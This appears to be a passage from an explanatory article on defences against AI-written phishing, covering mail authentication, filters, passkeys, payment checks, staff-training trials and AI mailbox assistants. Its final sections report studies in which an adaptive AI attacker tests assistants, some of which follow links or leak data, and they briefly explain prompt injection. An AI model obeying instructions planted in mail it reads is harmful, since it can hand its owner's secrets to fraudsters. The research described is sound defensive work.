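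Google reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65% after its rules took effect, with 265 billion fewer such messages sent in 2024. This is good evidence that senders complied, but not that fraud fell, because a fraudster with a lookalike domain can set up all three checks in an afternoon.

The rules also don't cover most of the mail from AI sales agents. On Salesforge's basic plan, an agent sends up to 7,500 emails a month, or about 250 a day, far below the threshold for bulk senders. Google applies its complaint limit to smaller senders too, but only for mail to personal accounts, and sales agents mostly write to work accounts. The rules matter more to shops, newsletters and political campaigns, which send large numbers of emails to personal accounts.

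### Filters that read the text

Filters that examine a message's wording are the defence most vulnerable to better writing. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems that treated bad grammar and odd sentence structure as signs of phishing. It also cites an experiment in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% when ChatGPT had written the spam.

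Their own filter classifies messages by vocabulary rather than by counting mistakes. It first corrects misspellings and separates words that senders have run together to confuse filters. It correctly classified 94.3% of the emails in a test meant to resemble real use. However, all the genuine emails came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002, and the phishing emails dated from 2015 to 2024, so a filter could do well by recognising the decade. Labelling every email genuine would have been right 83% of the time.

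If filters stopped relying on bad grammar and instead blocked whatever a language model seems to have written, they would also block the library's invitations and honest letters that people drafted with ChatGPT.

The filter in Braunschweig flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues point out that the sender names could have revealed the campaign once somebody had noticed the pattern. Filters can therefore catch later messages in a campaign that reuses names, domains or links, but this doesn't help the first recipients.

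### Filters that look at behaviour

Other filters compare a message with what is normal for its sender and recipient. Suspicious signals include a first email from an unknown domain, an unusual sending time and a request that doesn't fit the conversation. Proofpoint, which sells email security, argued in October 2026 that AI is weakening these signals too.

The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes Proofpoint's main example, in which someone contacted more than 30 estate agents at one firm, each from a different account and about a different property. Every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. The accounts were real mailboxes, and the link in the invitation began at a genuine Google address that redirected to an unrelated site. Estate agents have to answer strangers, so a first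 email from an unknown person was not unusual.

Proofpoint recommends judging messages by what the sender is trying to get the reader to do, and sells a product that does this. The article gives no figures for how many attacks either kind of filter catches. The example also does not show that AI wrote the emails. The Braunschweig expert needed seven minutes per email, and at that pace one person could have written 30 in three and a half hours.

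Some behavioural clues also remained. One enquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m., a meeting invitation followed 13 minutes later, and the link led to an unrelated site. A filter that follows links to their destination could catch this however natural the conversation seems. A fraudster whose emails contain no awkward language still needs a mailbox, a website or a bank account, and each of these leaves traces.

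### Language models as detectors

Defenders can also have a language model read each message. Heiding and colleagues tested this with 381 emails, including those they had sent to their volunteers. The model gave each email a suspicion score, and the researchers counted a score above 50% as a warning.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 18 | 11% | 0% |
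| AI-written, for the volunteers | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 2 to 50% | 100% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| Phishing by experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |

GPT-4o did much worse on the AI-written emails than on ordinary phishing, as one would expect of a detector that relies on crude wording. Claude did better on the AI-written ones. It often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and better writing would not have changed the address. Both models are now old, so the difference between them matters less than the finding that a model can detect well-written phishing.

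In the paper's headline result, Claude detected 97.25% of the phishing emails with no false alarms. The test included 363 phishing emails but only 18 genuine ones. A model that wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten would still get all 18 right about 15% of the time.

That uncertainty matters because most people get far more genuine email than phishing. Suppose an employee receives 1,000 genuine emails and five phishing emails in a month. If the detector flags 1% of the genuine ones, she gets ten false warnings along with about five correct ones. At 10%, she gets 100 false warnings and will probably stop reading them.

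Models caught more phishing when researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its purpose. The paper's introduction reports that this did not increase false alarms, but its results section notes that Mistral's model produced many.

### Passkeys and fake login pages

Much phishing leads to a fake login page, and passkeys defeat these pages almost completely. A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys that the user's phone or computer creates for one website. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in their password manager.

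To log someone in, the website sends a random number. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The website checks the signature with the public key. The browser gives the device the domain it is connected to, and the device only uses a key that belongs to that domain.

With a passkey, a bookkeeper who is fooled by a flawless email and a perfect copy of Microsoft's login page still gives the fraudster nothing to log in with. The copy is on another domain, so her device has no passkey for it and signs nothing. She can't type the passkey in by mistake either, because she has never seen it.

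One-time codes from a text message or an app are weaker than passkeys because a fake page can collect the code and pass it to the real website within seconds. Hardware security keys, which plug into a computer or tap against a phone, offer the same protection as passkeys.

An account with a passkey may still be vulnerable if it also accepts a password or has a weak recovery process, since a criminal can use those instead. A passkey also doesn't stop EvilTokens, because the victim approves the criminal's device on Microsoft's real page, where the passkey works normally. Organisations that don't need device code login, which EvilTokens relies on, can switch it off.

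Organisations can also limit what a criminal can do with a stolen account. Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each account only the access its owner needs, separating parts of the network and watching for unusual activity. They consider these technical controls more reliable than training, because some people will always click.

### Payments, donations and approvals

A passkey proves to the bank that the bookkeeper is the person logging in, but it doesn't show whether she is right to pay. If she believes the mill has changed banks, she will log in securely and send £18,000 to the fraudster. Similarly, a donor can use a passkey to approve a gift to a nonexistent charity, and a manager can use one to approve a false expense claim.

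The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with reported losses of about $3.05 billion, according to The Hacker News. That is an average of about $123,000 per complaint, though a few very large losses may account for much of the total.

The most useful defence is to confirm a request through a channel the fraudster doesn't control. For example, a bookkeeper who receives an emailed request from a supplier could phone the supplier on the number in last year's contract. She should not use a number from the email or treat an incoming call as confirmation, since the fraudster can provide the number or make the call, and AI can imitate a familiar voice.

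A company can also require a second person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. That person needs to check the change independently, because two people who read the same convincing email may both believe it. British banks compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. If a bookkeeper enters a supplier's name and the account belongs to someone else, she gets a warning, though the fraudster may have an explanation ready for the mismatch.

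### The training trial at UC San Diego Health

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest controlled tests of this method, which found very little benefit.

The trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, and ran for eight months in 2023. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, from a set of ten. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked got a fixed page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had just deceived them.

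On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email affected click rates far more. The table shows five of the ten emails, with an average for the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
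| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |

An organisation that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall from about 31% to 2% and might credit its training. The control group shows that the rate would have fallen just as much without training. Many earlier studies that reported better results had no control group.

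The benefit was small partly because few people saw much training. Only those who clicked got a training page, and fewer than 10% of staff clicked in the first month. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, so avoiding one phishing email did not guarantee avoiding the next.

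People who completed interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they chose to finish and may already have been more careful. People who completed more of the fixed pages became more likely to click. The trial also found no link between clicking and how recently people had taken the mandatory annual security course.

Other controlled trials had similar results. Ho and colleagues describe a trial of 14,000 employees, run by Lain and others, in which training gave no benefit and may have done harm. In a smaller trial by the same team, training worked no better than emails that warned of consequences for clicking, so training may help mainly as a reminder.

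### Whether training should use personalised mail

Most training teaches people to look for clues in the message, but AI agents remove some of these clues and make others misleading. In a user study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, people with moderate knowledge of phishing rated 35 AI-written emails. The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it (a correlation of −0.49). They treated personal details as evidence of honesty, although an agent can find such details in seconds.

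Czybik and colleagues therefore want training to include personalised phishing. Their results give this some support, because staff who had seen password-reset phishing in training clicked on a similar email far less often than on the personalised ones. They may have learned to recognise the password trick and little else, though the groups also differed in other ways.

No published trial seems to have tested whether training with personalised emails works. The San Diego trial used the same phishing emails for everybody. It adapted the training page to the email that had deceived the employee, but this did not help consistently. Francia and colleagues propose comparing training examples that match people's roles with generic ones. An employer would also have to decide how much research on its own staff is acceptable. Employees would be right to object to a simulated email that mentions their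 sick child, even if it might teach them something.

Francia and colleagues argue that training should concentrate on checking and reporting requests, and teach that personal details don't prove a message genuine. Participants in their study already doubted some well-written emails because the request was odd or because nobody at their workplace would make it by email. Such requests will probably remain a useful clue for longer than bad grammar, since fraudsters usually can't see how a company handles requests unless they have read a stolen mailbox.

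Reporting also protects people who didn't notice the fraud. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns that reached 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees reported only 5.6% of the emails. At that rate, if the 30 estate agents in Proofpoint's example had decided independently whether to report, there would have been an 82% chance of at least one report. The firm's security staff could then have blocked the website for everyone. To find the other emails, they would have had to search for the link, because each email had different wording.

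The university data also raise doubts about the training page usually shown after a click. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that encouraged reporting largely removed this effect, while pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. This is weak evidence because the data cover only 17 campaigns and include no untrained group, but it also favours teaching people to report suspicious emails over teaching them to spot warning signs.

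### AI assistants that read the recipient's mail

An AI assistant that manages a mailbox can check every message without the lapses caused by fatigue, but it can also be deceived by phishing. When an ordinary filter misses a phishing email, the reader still decides how to respond, whereas an assistant that can follow links and send replies may hand over a password before its owner has seen the message.

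Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how much an assistant's standing instructions affect this risk. He gave 11 models ten sets of instructions and had them judge 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 genuine ones, all synthetic. The phishing emails contained real malicious links. For each email, the model had to either proceed with the link or block it. The table shows the average results across the 11 models for five of the sets.

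| Emphasis of the instructions | Phishing let through | Genuine email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance | 30% | 30% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| The bare task | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

With security-first instructions, the assistants stopped most phishing but also stopped more than half of the genuine email. GPT-4o-mini's results changed the most with its instructions. It let through less than 1% of the phishing when told to put security first and 97% when told to put efficiency first. A company that tells its assistant to avoid delays may weaken its security without realising it.

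More specific instructions seemed to help overall, but they made the models worse at catching phishing emails sent from the same domain as their links. When Litvak told the models to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the genuine email. But it caught only 30% of the 73 phishing emails in which the two domains matched, much like the message from hartmill-accounts.example. Across all 11 models, the instruction reduced detection of these emails to 43%, from 81% with only the bare task.

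The instruction also worked badly for genuine emails that link to another company's website, such as online meeting invitations. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 such emails in an extra test. The main test did not reveal this problem because the sender and link matched in 98.4% of its genuine emails.

Litvak concludes that instructions alone can't close the gap, because a model that sees only the text can't determine who owns a domain. Part of his evidence is weak because he retested three models on ten emails that all three had already missed, so it is unsurprising that they missed most of them again. But his argument is sound, and letting the assistant look up domains is a straightforward remedy. A lookup of hartmill-accounts.example would show that it was registered last week.

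Most models in that study were small or are now old. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested newer ones in October against an AI attacker. The attacker wrote phishing emails, observed how an assistant handled them and revised its method to deceive that assistant more often. All the companies and secrets were fictional, and no email reached a real mailbox.

None of the six assistants made mistakes on old phishing emails from public collections. The table shows how each assistant responded to emails adapted to it. An assistant "set aside" an email if it reported, archived or ignored it or tried to unsubscribe. It "complied" if it followed the link, supplied information or drafted an unsafe reply.

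| Model | Phishing set aside | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |

Each row is based on only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance. Tan and colleagues then tried a general version of the attack on nine other models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 set aside at least ten of the 11 phishing emails. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max set aside at most one and complied with between five and ten. Several of these weaker models are small and cheap, which makes them attractive to companies that want to process every message.

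The best results are less impressive than they look, because an assistant can get a perfect detection rate by setting aside nearly every email. Claude Opus 4.8 set aside all 11 phishing emails, but also all nine genuine ones in the same test, and reported four of the nine as suspicious. GPT-5.6 set aside eight of the nine genuine emails and reported five. However, archiving a genuine newsletter can be the right choice, and in other batches Opus reported no more than two genuine emails.

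Assistants seem to recognise the old signs of phishing best. Urgent emails deceived them less often than calm ones that appeared to continue existing work. When the researchers rewrote the general attack to rely on authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email. People who have learned that phishing is always urgent may also miss the calm emails.

The benchmark doesn't cover prompt injection, in which an email contains hidden or disguised instructions for the assistant. A model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text, so it may mistake the email's instructions for its owner's. Better detection reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so the safest approach is to limit what the assistant can do after it has read a stranger's message. An assistant that can only label mail and write drafts can still make mistakes, but it can't send a password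 to anyone. If the assistant can send mail, the sending tool should require the owner's approval for any message that contains private information or goes to a new address.

### Practical advice

Few of these precautions require anyone to judge how well an email is written.

- Confirm any unexpected request for money, passwords, codes or changed bank details through a channel you already know. Use a saved phone number or type the website's address yourself. Correct details about your job or family don't make this unnecessary.
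- Use passkeys wherever they are available, starting with your email account, because anyone who controls it can reset many of your other passwords. Never enter a login code that someone has sent you to connect a device you don't recognise.
- Before donating, look up the charity in an official register, such as the Charity Commission's for England and Wales or the Internal Revenue Service's search tool in the United States. A listing shows that the charity exists, not that it sent the email, so give through its own website and not through the link. Some small charities and churches are genuine but not listed.
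- Report suspicious messages to your employer or mail provider even if you didn't click. If you have already paid, call your bank immediately, before you report the fraud to anyone else.
- Unsubscribe only from senders you recognise, preferably with the button in your mail program. Mark everything else as spam, because an unsubscribe link in a fraudulent email may lead to a fake page or confirm that somebody reads your address.
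- Limit public details that help a fraudster more than anyone else, such as who approves payments, which suppliers you use and when the finance director is on holiday. Removing every name and job title is impractical for most organisations.
- Organisations should set their DMARC policy to "reject" once their genuine mail passes, require two people to check new bank details, and make reporting as easy as pressing a button. They should also thank employees who delay an urgent payment to check it, even when the request turns out to be real.
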